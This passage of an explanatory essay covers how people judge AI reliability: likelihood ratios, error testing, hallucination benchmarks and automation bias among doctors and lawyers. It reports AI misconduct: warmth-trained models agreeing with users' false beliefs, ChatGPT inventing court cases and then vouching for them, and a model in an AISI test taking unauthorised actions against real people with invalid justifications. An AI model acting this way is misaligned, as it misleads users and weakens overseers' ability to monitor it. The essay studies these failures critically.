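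odds after seeing the sign = odds before seeing it × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* of a sign is how often it appears in reliable systems divided by how often it appears in unreliable ones. Suppose a firm is considering a budgeting assistant and thinks it equally likely to be reliable or unreliable, so the odds that it is reliable are 1 to 1. In a demonstration, the assistant has a caring, reflective manner. If 90 per cent of reliable systems and 80 per cent of unreliable ones have this manner, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.8, or 1.125. The odds become 1.125 to 1, a probability of about 53 per cent, so the demonstration should hardly change the firm's opinion.

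These percentages are invented, but they show why a buyer can go wrong if she considers only that every reliable system she has used seemed thoughtful. She also needs to know what share of unreliable systems seemed thoughtful. If only 10 per cent did, the ratio would be 9 and the probability that a thoughtful-seeming system is reliable would rise to 90 per cent.

Several weak signs can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.125, would raise the probability from 50 to about 64 per cent. But a name, a friendly voice and a warm tone often come from a single design decision, so a buyer who has noticed one of them learns little from the others.

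The firm could instead test the assistant on past budgets for which it knows the right figures. If the assistant's true error rate is p, and the cases are independent, its chance of making no errors in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. After n cases without an error, the firm can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 3/n, which is 3 per cent after 100 cases and 1 per cent after 300. "95 per cent confident" means that a system with a higher error rate would pass the test less than one time in twenty.

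The firm can use Bayes' rule to compare the test with the demonstration. Suppose that reliable systems make errors in 1 per cent of budgets and unreliable ones in 5 per cent. A reliable system will complete 100 budgets without an error about 37 per cent of the time, and an unreliable one about 0.6 per cent of the time. The likelihood ratio is about 62, so an error-free test raises the probability that the system is reliable from 50 to about 98 per cent. Even a reliable system will usually make at least one error in a test of this length. If there is exactly one error in n budgets, the firm can be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 4.7/n.

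The calculation holds only if the test cases represent the work the system will do. If all 300 budgets come from established departments, the result doesn't measure ALEX-3's reliability in the newly acquired unit, where it gets one draft in five wrong. The cases must also be independent, and 300 versions of one template are closer to a single case than to 300. If the vendor replaces the underlying model after the test, the firm is no longer using the system it tested.

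Testing also requires many cases when errors are rare but serious. To show that a system fails less than once in 10,000 cases, a firm would need about 30,000 cases without a failure. And some work, such as advice on a reorganisation, has no set of correct answers to check against. People understandably rely on their impressions there, but the lack of a good test doesn't make those impressions more informative.

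### Manner and accuracy come apart

A caring manner is probably about as likely in an unreliable model as in a reliable one (a likelihood ratio close to one), because developers can train a model's manner separately from its accuracy. In what they call *persona training* or *character training*, developers change how a model communicates, such as how warm or formal it is, while the model still presents itself as an AI assistant. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Personality test shows how AI chatbots mimic human traits* (2025) describes a study of 18 models which found that researchers could reliably measure and precisely shape a chatbot's personality.

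A model can also be capable without having a pleasant manner. When OpenAI released its GPT-6.2 models in November 2026, its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post that they were "very smart" but that the company had more work to do on making them "nice to work with" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*).

Manner is even less useful for choosing between products if it is much the same in all of them. According to a published summary of *Same Voice, Different Lab*, a study of leading models' personalities, the models' rankings of personality traits had an average correlation of 0.76, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The most similar pair, Claude 4.5 and GPT-5, came from rival companies and had a correlation of 0.91.

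Models seem to differ more in the harm they avoid than in the help they visibly give. Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, scored ten models on 48,540 simulated conversations. The spread in scores was 15.9 percentage points for showing desirable behaviours and 38.6 for avoiding undesirable ones. A buyer who picked a model for its emotional support would be judging it on something that most of the ten did well. An AI model did the scoring, though human experts agreed with it in 83 per cent of the cases they reviewed.

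The best evidence on whether a warm manner affects accuracy is an experiment by Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and told GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and compared each warm model with its original on four sets of questions with verifiable answers.

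The original models' error rates ranged from 4 to 35 per cent across these tasks. After warmth training, error rates rose on all four:

| Questions | Increase in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medical knowledge | 8.6 |
| Common falsehoods | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories | 5.4 |
| Trivia | 4.9 |

Across all tasks and models, warmth training made a wrong answer 7.4 percentage points more likely. The paper's abstract gives a higher range of 10 to 30 points.

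The effect was larger when users stated a false belief, such as that the capital of France is London. The warm models' error rate was then 11 percentage points higher than the originals', often because they agreed with the user. The gap also widened, to 11.9 points, when users expressed sadness, even without a false belief. When users expressed admiration for the model, the gap narrowed to 5.2 points.

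Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether any kind of retraining would have done the same damage. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher to 13 lower than those of the original models. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had smaller and less consistent effects.

In this experiment, a warm manner was evidence of lower accuracy. That may not hold for finished products, because a company that spends money on warmth may also spend it on accuracy. The models date from 2024, and commercial developers can use more elaborate methods, perhaps including examples of warm but honest disagreement. The researchers don't claim that every way of making a model warmer will make it less accurate. But their results are strong evidence that adding warmth doesn't by itself make a model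 more accurate, and that adding it carelessly can make the model less accurate.

Ordinary benchmarks would not have revealed the problem. On general tests of knowledge and mathematics, the warm models scored about as well as the originals, except for the smallest, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. So a firm that buys a model with excellent published scores and then has it retrained to sound like a friendly colleague can't rely on those scores alone. It would need to test the retrained model, including with questions from users who are upset or mistaken.

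### Guessing

Leading models all write fluently, but they differ greatly in how they respond to questions they can't answer correctly. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures this with factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. A model that always answers and is never partly right has a rate of 100 per cent, even if most of its answers are correct.

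Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) puts the rate in October 2026 at 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11 per cent for Gemini 4 Carbon, but 50 per cent for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports a rate of 59 per cent in November for OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra. Yet GPT-6.2 Astra ranked second among all models in both overall intelligence and factual accuracy.

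These rates are easy to misread as error rates. The benchmark also publishes each model's accuracy or a net score, which appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong. From these figures it is possible to work out roughly what happens to 100 questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
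| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79 | 12 | 9 | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest hallucination rate in the table, but it also answers the most questions correctly. It gives fewer wrong answers than Claude Opus 5.5 but more than twice as many as Gemini 4 Carbon. An office that looks up every important fact might prefer the model that answers more questions correctly, while one that copies answers straight into documents might prefer the model that more often declines to answer. Neither office could make this choice based on which model seems more intelligent.

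A low rate doesn't indicate intelligence either. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, had a rate of 8 per cent. The rate can also vary within one model. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 4 per cent at medium effort and 11 per cent at high effort, so a firm needs to test a model at the settings its staff will use.

Models guess partly because developers reward them for it. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue that early training in next-word prediction creates statistical pressure towards plausible falsehoods. Tests that count only right answers then reward guessing. On such a test, a guess with a 20 per cent chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while "I don't know" scores nothing. If a wrong answer loses a point, the same guess loses 0.6 points on average, and guessing improves the expected score only when the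 chance of being right is above 50 per cent.

Kalai and colleagues describe hallucinations as confident and plausible. A reader who looks for hesitation, as they might with a junior colleague, will therefore miss many of them.

### When seeming intelligent is a good sign

A system can also seem intelligent because people have seen it do good work. Suppose a manager sees ALEX-3 reconcile two ledgers that her team had failed to reconcile for a week. Most unreliable systems would have failed, so the success is strong evidence of reliability and she is right to trust the system more. She has in effect watched a small test. A thoughtful tone is weaker evidence, because a poor system can have one too. People who have used a system for months may have seen hundreds of such tests, and may be summarizing the results when they call it clever.

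General capability also carries over between tasks to some extent. Claude Fable 5.2 leads Artificial Analysis' overall index and its measure of factual accuracy, and GPT-6.2 Astra is second on both. Someone who judged from a few hard problems that both models were highly capable would have been right to expect them to know more facts than most rivals.

But even the best models are better at some tasks than others. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports results from the research group Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166 against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record in mathematics, but it trailed Fable 5.1 by 164 to 167 in software engineering. These gaps are small. Mowshowitz describes a larger one within GPT-6.2 Astra, which he finds able to solve extremely hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted.

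Good performance on one task is stronger evidence about similar tasks than about different ones. If ALEX-3 explains a difficult tax rule well, that is good evidence that it can explain other tax rules. It is weaker evidence that it will copy 400 figures between sheets without dropping a row, or notice when the manager asked for the wrong year.

### What systems report about themselves

A firm could also ask the system how reliable it is, or why it made a decision. The answer is useful only if it varies with the facts. If a system describes itself as careful whether or not it is, that description has a likelihood ratio of one, so it is no evidence that the system is careful.

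Self-descriptions may be too flattering. Mainz University's *Chatbots with personality?* describes a study from November 2026 that compared the self-descriptions of seven language models with those of 70 people. The models described themselves as more conscientious, agreeable and emotionally stable than the people did. The seven included ChatGPT-3.5 and Orca 2, which are very weak by current standards, so it would be unwise to trust a person or an AI system with work such as bookkeeping because of how conscientious they say they are.

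More worrying evidence comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions against real people who had nothing to do with the test. The institute reports that no real-world harm resulted (AISI, 2026). Its researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model frequently went ahead even in situations where it stated, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people.

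The model's stated reasons were unreliable too. It often concluded that the people it was targeting were simulated, and gave invalid justifications. Other companies' models produced similar results, though the problems were particularly prominent in Mythos 5. Järviniemi and colleagues warn that invalid justifications could make AI systems harder to monitor.

The setting was unusual, and the result doesn't show that models generally act against what they say. But it gives organisations reason not to rely on a system's answer, however thoughtful, when they ask whether it would do something harmful. To find out how the system behaves, they have to observe it at work.

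A model's explanation of an ordinary answer can also leave out what produced the answer. *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023) gave models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then chose option A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Anthropic researchers tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer, and put hints about the answer in the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1. A system's sensible explanation for a budget cut may therefore have little to do with how the system arrived at the cut. The argument may still be a good one, and a reviewer can check it against the accounts.

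Some introspective reports do seem to be partly accurate. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept into a running model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time under the best conditions, and it rarely reported one when Lindsey had inserted nothing. This is hard to explain unless the reports depended in some way on the model's internal state. But a method that misses about four cases in five is not a sound basis for approving a budget. The models tested are also now old, and current ones may do better or worse.

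Statements of confidence are the most useful kind of self-report, because a firm can check them against results. A system is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. Kadavath and colleagues found in 2022 that large language models could be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format.

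Suppose 20 of 1,000 drafts contain errors and ALEX-3 marks 100 drafts as doubtful. If 15 of the bad drafts are among the 100, reviewers who start there will find most of them by checking a tenth of the total. If the marks are random, they will find about two. Calibration alone doesn't make the marks useful. A system that attached "98 per cent confident" to all 1,000 drafts would be perfectly calibrated, but reviewers wouldn't know which to check first.

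### How weaker review multiplies errors

An unreliable impression of a system does harm when it changes how carefully people check the system's work. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions and 2 per cent of them, or 200, are wrong. If reviewers catch 60 per cent of the errors, 80 get through. If they come to see the system as a capable colleague and catch only 50 per cent, 100 get through. The organisation then makes 25 per cent more mistakes, even though the system is as accurate as before. If reviewers had still caught 60 per cent, the system's error rate would have had to rise from 2 to 2.5 per cent for 100 errors to get through.

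A small decline in how many errors reviewers catch causes the largest proportional increase in missed errors at the most careful organisations. If reviewers who catch 95 per cent of errors start to catch 90 per cent, the number they miss doubles, from 10 to 20 out of 200. The catch rate falls by half as many percentage points as in the first example, but the proportional increase in missed errors is four times as large.

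More relaxed review can also cancel out an improvement in the system. If a better model halves the error rate to 1 per cent, 100 of the 10,000 decisions are wrong. If reviewers then relax and catch only 20 per cent of those errors, 80 get through, the same number as before. The organisation may still be better off because it has saved the reviewers' time, and this can be reasonable when the errors are minor, but it is a bad result if the organisation bought the better model to reduce mistakes.

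All these sums treat every error as equally easy to catch. The warmth experiment suggests this is too optimistic, since the warm models more often erred by agreeing with a user's false belief. If a manager wrongly tells ALEX-3 that a shortfall is only a matter of timing, and its draft repeats this, she is less likely to notice the error than a reviewer who has not seen her message.

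## Doctors, lawyers and other professional users

Organisations often count on professionals to catch an AI system's mistakes. Expertise could help professionals recognise a wrong answer and make them less impressed by a humanlike manner. Reani, He and Bao (2026) examined the second possibility in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, with 1,256 people and a chatbot that recommended an investment.

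The participants were not practising professionals. Reani and colleagues recruited them through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and more than 90 per cent were from the United States. They rated their own knowledge of finance on a seven-point scale, so the study compares people by how much they think they know.

Each participant used one of eight versions of the chatbot, assigned at random. The versions combined a human photo or a picture of a computer, the name David or a bot code, and a friendly or procedural writing style. Participants then rated how human the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted its competence (*cognitive trust*) and its goodwill (*affective trust*), and how risky it would be to follow its advice. The friendly style raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale and the photo by 0.20, while the name made no difference.

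No version produced significantly more trust than the others. But participants who saw the chatbot as more human trusted it more, whichever version they had used. In the researchers' regression model, the strength of this link depends on knowledge:

extra cognitive trust per point of human-likeness = 0.303 − 0.023 × knowledge rating

That is 0.25 points of trust for someone one standard deviation below the average in knowledge (a rating of 2.3) and 0.17 for someone one standard deviation above it (5.6). The link was therefore about 30 per cent weaker among people who considered themselves knowledgeable.

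People with more cognitive trust saw less risk in following the advice. Through cognitive trust, each extra point of human-likeness went with a drop in perceived risk of 0.09 points among the less knowledgeable and 0.06 among the more knowledgeable. (The second effect is given as positive in the paper's abstract, but it is negative in the results.) Human-likeness also had a direct link to higher perceived risk, which was stronger among the more knowledgeable, at 0.16 points. On balance, the more knowledgeable saw slightly more risk when the chatbot seemed more human. The full model accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in perceived risk.

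These are correlations, and the random assignment does little to show what caused them, because the most and least humanlike versions differed by only 0.57 points in how human they seemed. If human-likeness caused trust at the average rate in the regression, that difference would raise cognitive trust by about 0.12 points, too little to detect reliably with about 157 people per version. The study also had no right or wrong advice, so it can't show whether knowledge helps people reject a bad recommendation, something trials with doctors can show.

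### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a study of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the doctors received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

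Three reviewers scored the doctors' diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with unchanged advice averaged 84.9 per cent, and doctors with flawed advice averaged 73.3 per cent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70 per cent of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

The trial had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from believing bad advice. If the errors lowered scores only in the three flawed cases, scores in those cases fell by about 28 points, to about 60 per cent. In that case, the wrong advice made these doctors do worse than they would have alone only if they would have scored above that level without AI.

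Other research suggests that wrong AI advice does make professionals perform worse than they would unaided. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes this effect in a simulation with 223 healthcare professionals. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI recommendations reduced clinicians' accuracy, even when the clinicians were shown visual explanations of the AI's output.

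Experience gives professionals some protection against wrong AI suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion for cancer. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the next 40. The table shows how often the radiologists gave the correct rating.

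| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

With correct suggestions, the three groups did about equally well, so a hospital that looked only at those cases would see no benefit from experience. The very experienced radiologists rejected wrong suggestions much more often than the others, but still gave the wrong rating for more than half of those mammograms. The supposed AI product misled radiologists without showing any personality. It had no name and did not chat or explain its suggestions, though the radiologists may still have thought it was intelligent.

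Conversational systems give professionals more information for judging an answer, including sources. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries 16 questions each. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an answer from CORA, a system that searches and cites medical literature. They judged whether each cited source supported that answer, and they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

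The citations seem to have strongly influenced whether physicians kept a correct answer when CORA was wrong. Physicians who started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when none of the citations seemed to support CORA, but in only 8 of 23 when at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign supportive citations at random. Physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read its sources more generously.

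The physicians had some reason to rely on the citations. Chanda and colleagues' figures imply that about 85 per cent of CORA's right answers and 46 per cent of its wrong ones had a supporting citation, according to most of the physicians who checked each answer. That is a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, so a supporting citation is modest evidence that an answer is right. The physicians appear to have treated it as stronger evidence than that.

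The harm overreliance does in practice depends on how often the advice is wrong. Researchers studying bad advice have to supply plenty of it, and in Qazi and colleagues' trial half the recommendations given to one group contained errors. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which pathologists used a much more accurate system. Its output was wrong in 120 of 5,264 AI-assisted readings, and in 12 of those 120 a pathologist did worse by adopting the wrong output. That is about one in 440 of all the readings, but one in ten of those where the system was wrong.

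Doctors also do better when they have some indication of which advice to doubt. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) describes a second trial, in which Qazi and colleagues gave 72 AI-trained physicians recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on accuracy ratings from three other language models. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). General training in AI had evidently left room for improvement, which is unsurprising, because knowing that a system sometimes errs isn't enough to identify which recommendations are wrong.

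### Good advice that doctors reject

Professionals can rely on advice too little as well as too much. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians who started with a wrong answer failed to adopt CORA's correct one 36 per cent of the time, and those who started with a right answer gave it up for CORA's wrong one 35 per cent of the time. Because CORA was usually right, the first mistake was much more common, with 61 cases compared with 17 of the second.

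An earlier trial found a larger gap between what the model could do and what doctors gained from using it. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to GPT-4 improved the diagnostic reasoning of doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, among the 50 participants, the median score was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent with conventional resources alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors who didn't have it. Some doctors may have rejected the model's good answers, and others may never have seen them because they asked poor questions.

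Later trials have been more encouraging. According to *AI Consilium*, doctors in a second trial by Goh and colleagues managed patients' care better with GPT-4, though they took longer. In a 2026 trial by Selin Everett and colleagues, doctors made better diagnoses with AI whether they saw its opinion before or after forming their own. Doctors using AI did not clearly outperform the AI alone in either trial.

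Medical Economics describes an essay, published in *JAMA* in August 2026, that argues from results like these that where AI alone consistently outperforms humans alone, it also outperforms the two together, so doctors who oversee it might make care worse. Written cases make the task easier for the AI, however, because someone has already examined the patient and chosen which facts to include. A doctor who overrules a system after noticing something that nobody wrote down is not relying on it too little.

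Professionals' opinions of AI are a poor guide to whether they will rely on it too much or too little. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* reports that only 47 per cent of the acute-care clinicians surveyed agreed that AI gives reliable and accurate insights, and one described the right attitude as "trust, but verify". A clinician who believes this may still accept a wrong suggestion when busy. Overconfidence seems to lead to the opposite mistake. *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) cites research in which people who overestimated their own performance relied too little on an accurate AI system.

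### An empathic system with the same predictions

None of these trials varied how much of a mind the system seemed to have. Zhang, Bae and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Emotion-Adaptive Large Language Model–Driven Clinical Decision Support*, for which they built two versions of one clinical system. Both used data from phones and fitness trackers to predict when a person was intoxicated with cannabis. The basic version explained its predictions in a uniform style. The empathic version estimated the user's emotions from a camera and the user's messages, then adjusted its explanations, for instance by giving a stressed user smaller steps and a more supportive tone.

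All 33 participants tried both versions. On two questions about trust and reliability, they rated the empathic version 7.85 and 7.79 out of 10, and the basic version 5.91 and 6.12. Both versions used predictions from the same model, so better predictions can't explain the difference. Better explanations may account for some of it, since participants also found the empathic version clearer. Only four participants were clinicians, and most were graduate students.

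Sorin and Klang (2026), in *Empathy Cuts Both Ways in Clinical AI*, pointed out that a manner that makes correct advice easier to accept may also make wrong advice harder to reject. *Authors' Reply* (2026) agreed that the study's data neither show nor rule out such overreliance, because the researchers had not varied whether the advice was correct.

Sorin and Klang propose an experiment to determine whether empathy in advice improves users' understanding or only persuades them. Users would judge a case, see advice, and then judge the case again. The advice would be either right or wrong and either empathic or neutral in tone, with the same clinical content in both tones. If empathy improves understanding, users should accept more of the right advice and less of the wrong advice when the tone is empathic. If it only persuades, they should accept more of both.

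*What's the Difference?* (2026) used parts of this design, comparing humanlike and machine-like voices that gave identical medical content. But its participants were mostly under 35 and had little experience with such technology, and the researchers tested how they reacted to advice that confirmed or contradicted their view, not whether they reached the correct diagnosis.

*Annie, Are You Okay?* cites an experiment in which radiologists rated identical advice less favourably when it was labelled as coming from an AI. The label didn't change how accurate they were or how much they relied on the advice, so giving an AI system a human name or a warmer tone seems unlikely to change their behaviour much. This evidence is indirect, because a label changes how competent people expect a source to be as well as whether they think it has a mind. It is also weak evidence about long conversations, in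 which a system can answer objections and restate its case.

### Invented cases in court

Lawyers' mistakes with AI leave a public record. Charlotin's database *AI Hallucination Cases* lists court decisions that deal with false material from generative AI, mostly citations of cases that don't exist. In December 2025, when the database held 712 cases, Ochsner's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* reported that five or six new ones were appearing each day. By 12 October 2026 it held 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data.

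Most of the people involved are not lawyers. Vaquill counted 885 American entries for people who represented themselves and 587 that involved lawyers. But the lawyers' entries rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, by the barrister Matthew Lee (2026), had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases in the United Kingdom by late October.

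These counts cannot show how often lawyers who use AI make this mistake, because nobody knows how many filings contain unnoticed false citations or how many AI-assisted filings are sound. AI use has also grown quickly. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96 per cent of law firms' summer associates said they used AI at work, up from 80 per cent a year earlier.

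The best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca*, began when a passenger sued the airline Avianca over an injury from a serving cart. Avianca argued that he had sued too late. His lawyer, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline, and it produced a general argument without any cases. When he then asked for supporting case law and specific holdings, ChatGPT invented them, including a case called *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*.

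Schwartz looked for *Varghese* and couldn't find it. He later told the court he had supposed it might be unpublished or hard to access. He asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, and it replied that it was. When he asked for its source, it apologised for the confusion and repeated that the case existed and was available in the main legal databases. It gave the same assurance about the other cases. A colleague, Peter LoDuca, signed the filing without reading any of the authorities.

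The passenger's two lawyers did not open each case in a legal database and read it. Avianca's lawyers told the court that they had looked for the cases and couldn't find several of them. When the judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to supply copies, they filed text that ChatGPT had written. In June 2023 the judge found that both men had acted in bad faith through "conscious avoidance" and misleading statements to the court, and imposed a $5,000 penalty.

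Schwartz told the court that he had taken ChatGPT for a kind of super search engine. He said he overestimated it because he thought it retrieved documents, so it might return the wrong case but wouldn't write a new one. His account suggests that ChatGPT's apparent mind wasn't the main cause of his mistake, although he questioned it much as he might have questioned a junior colleague. The conversational format did make one error easier, since he could ask ChatGPT to vouch for its own work and receive a reassuring reply.

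Other cases involve even less of an apparent mind. A *Guardian* report from November 2026, quoted in The Cedar Lounge Revolution's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026), describes a senior Crown prosecutor who cited a non-existent case to the High Court in England. The citation reportedly came from an AI response during an internet search. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites research by Magesh and colleagues that put the hallucination rate at 17 to 33 per cent for specialist legal research tools that look up documents before they answer. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, a lawyer admitted using one such tool, Westlaw's CoCounsel.

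Judges' offices have made similar mistakes. In October 2025, two American federal judges, Julien Neals and Henry Wingate, acknowledged issuing rulings with errors that came from AI tools. An intern had used ChatGPT in one office and a law clerk had used Perplexity in the other, and both offices released the drafts before the usual review.

### Rival explanations

Professionals may rely on AI too much because it seems to have a mind. Other possible reasons include fluent wording, time pressure, the system's past good performance, and the norms of the profession. These often occur together. For example, a lawyer with an hour before a deadline may read a polished draft from a system that has been right all month, in an office where everyone uses it.

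The system's *past performance* probably contributed to the radiologists' errors, because Dratsch and colleagues made its first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility. But every radiologist saw those correct suggestions, so the experiment can't show how much they mattered. To measure their effect, researchers would need to give some participants a good early record and others a mixed one, and then show everyone the same wrong suggestion.

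Fluent wording is a plausible cause of doctors' deference to AI, but *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that the studies it reviewed did not test it. Researchers could give doctors the same diagnosis and evidence in either polished prose or terse notes, with no name or first-person remarks in either version. Both versions would also have to express the same confidence, because a doctor who defers more to "certainly" than to "possibly" may be responding to the claim and not to its style. Citations need a separate test, in which researchers randomly choose which answers include a source that seems supportive.

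The registration of Qazi and colleagues' first trial, as MedPath reproduces it, lists time pressure, fatigue and financial incentives among the things that could make overreliance worse. The trial did not test time pressure. Both groups had 75 minutes, or 12.5 minutes per case, which is more than many doctors get with a patient. A trial that gave some doctors three minutes per case would show whether haste makes them more likely to accept wrong advice in particular or worse overall. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer more as an AI system's output becomes harder to verify, which is relevant because hard checks are usually also slow.

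*Professional norms* could reduce or increase reliance on AI. Lawyers already had a duty to verify what they file, and courts have punished those who didn't. Entries involving lawyers still rose in 2026, though growth in AI use could explain this even if each lawyer had become more careful. Norms can also encourage reliance when a hospital approves a system or a respected legal publisher sells it. In an experiment, researchers could tell some professionals that their employer has approved a tool, and others that they will have to justify each decision to a senior colleague.

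To isolate the effect of an apparent mind, researchers could start from Sorin and Klang's design and measure how much intelligence and experience participants attribute to the system. Without that measure, any effect of empathic wording could be due to clearer explanation or politeness instead. Attributed intelligence is especially worth measuring because it was associated with following ChatGPT's advice among members of the public. The clinician trials described here did not report it.

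The evidence so far suggests that professionals over-rely on AI for reasons that don't require an apparent mind. Radiologists followed bare ratings, dermatologists gave up correct answers when a citation looked supportive, and a prosecutor cited a case that reportedly came from a search result. A humanlike manner might still add to these effects, but a trial would have to be large to detect it. Qazi and colleagues found a 14-point difference with only 44 doctors. Because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, a similar trial would need about 16 times as many doctors, or roughly 700, to detect an effect a quarter as large.

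## Employers that treat AI systems as staff

An employer can make an AI system look like a colleague without changing the software, by giving it a name, a job title and performance targets and putting it on the organisation chart beside the people it works with. An executive at a logistics company told Wiles and colleagues that the firm treats its system as "technically an equivalent peer on your team", with a job description and targets. A few people usually decide to do this, but their decision can affect everyone who later reviews the system's work.

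### What firms do, and why

Wiles and colleagues use "AI employee" to mean an AI agent (software that can take actions as well as return text) that an organisation has given a standard role. The role might include access to data, a set of tasks or some authority to act. The technology is often the same as in an agent that a worker runs personally. Their imagined example is Heath Ledger, an accounts-payable agent that gets monthly performance reviews and that colleagues contact through a shared inbox.

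In July 2024, the software company Lattice announced that it would be the first organisation to give AI workers official employee records, according to the technology publication Every. Its chief executive, Sarah Franklin, said the company would onboard them, train them and set them goals, as it did for people. *Adding AI 'employees' is backfiring by creating new office scapegoats* (Rogelberg, 2026) recounts that Lattice, which had already laid off 15 per cent of its human staff, retreated after a public backlash.

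Other firms still treat AI systems as staff. BNY, a large American bank, reports that "digital employees" work on its payments team. Fortune (2026) reports that staff at the software company ClickUp now spend much of their time directing agents and reviewing what they produce, and that a chart lists each agent by name with its owner. Vendors encourage this way of talking. Microsoft has advertised its agents as a way to "scale your team", and Amazon has promoted "intelligent teammates".

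Employers give several reasons for treating AI systems as staff. Two human resources (HR) executives said at a conference that it raised productivity and put their companies on the cutting edge, which got Wiles interested in the practice, according to The Star's *We're only starting to grasp the pitfalls of using AI at work* (2026). Matthew Kropp of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), one of Wiles's co-authors, told Rogelberg that managers also hope it will make employees more willing to accept AI.

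A better argument for treating AI agents more like employees is that it helps leaders decide which work to give to people and which to machines. Fuller (2026) makes this argument in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, which recommends giving agents defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation, while people remain responsible for oversight. But a firm could do all of this for a system called "Invoice processing 3", so it is not a reason to give agents human names.

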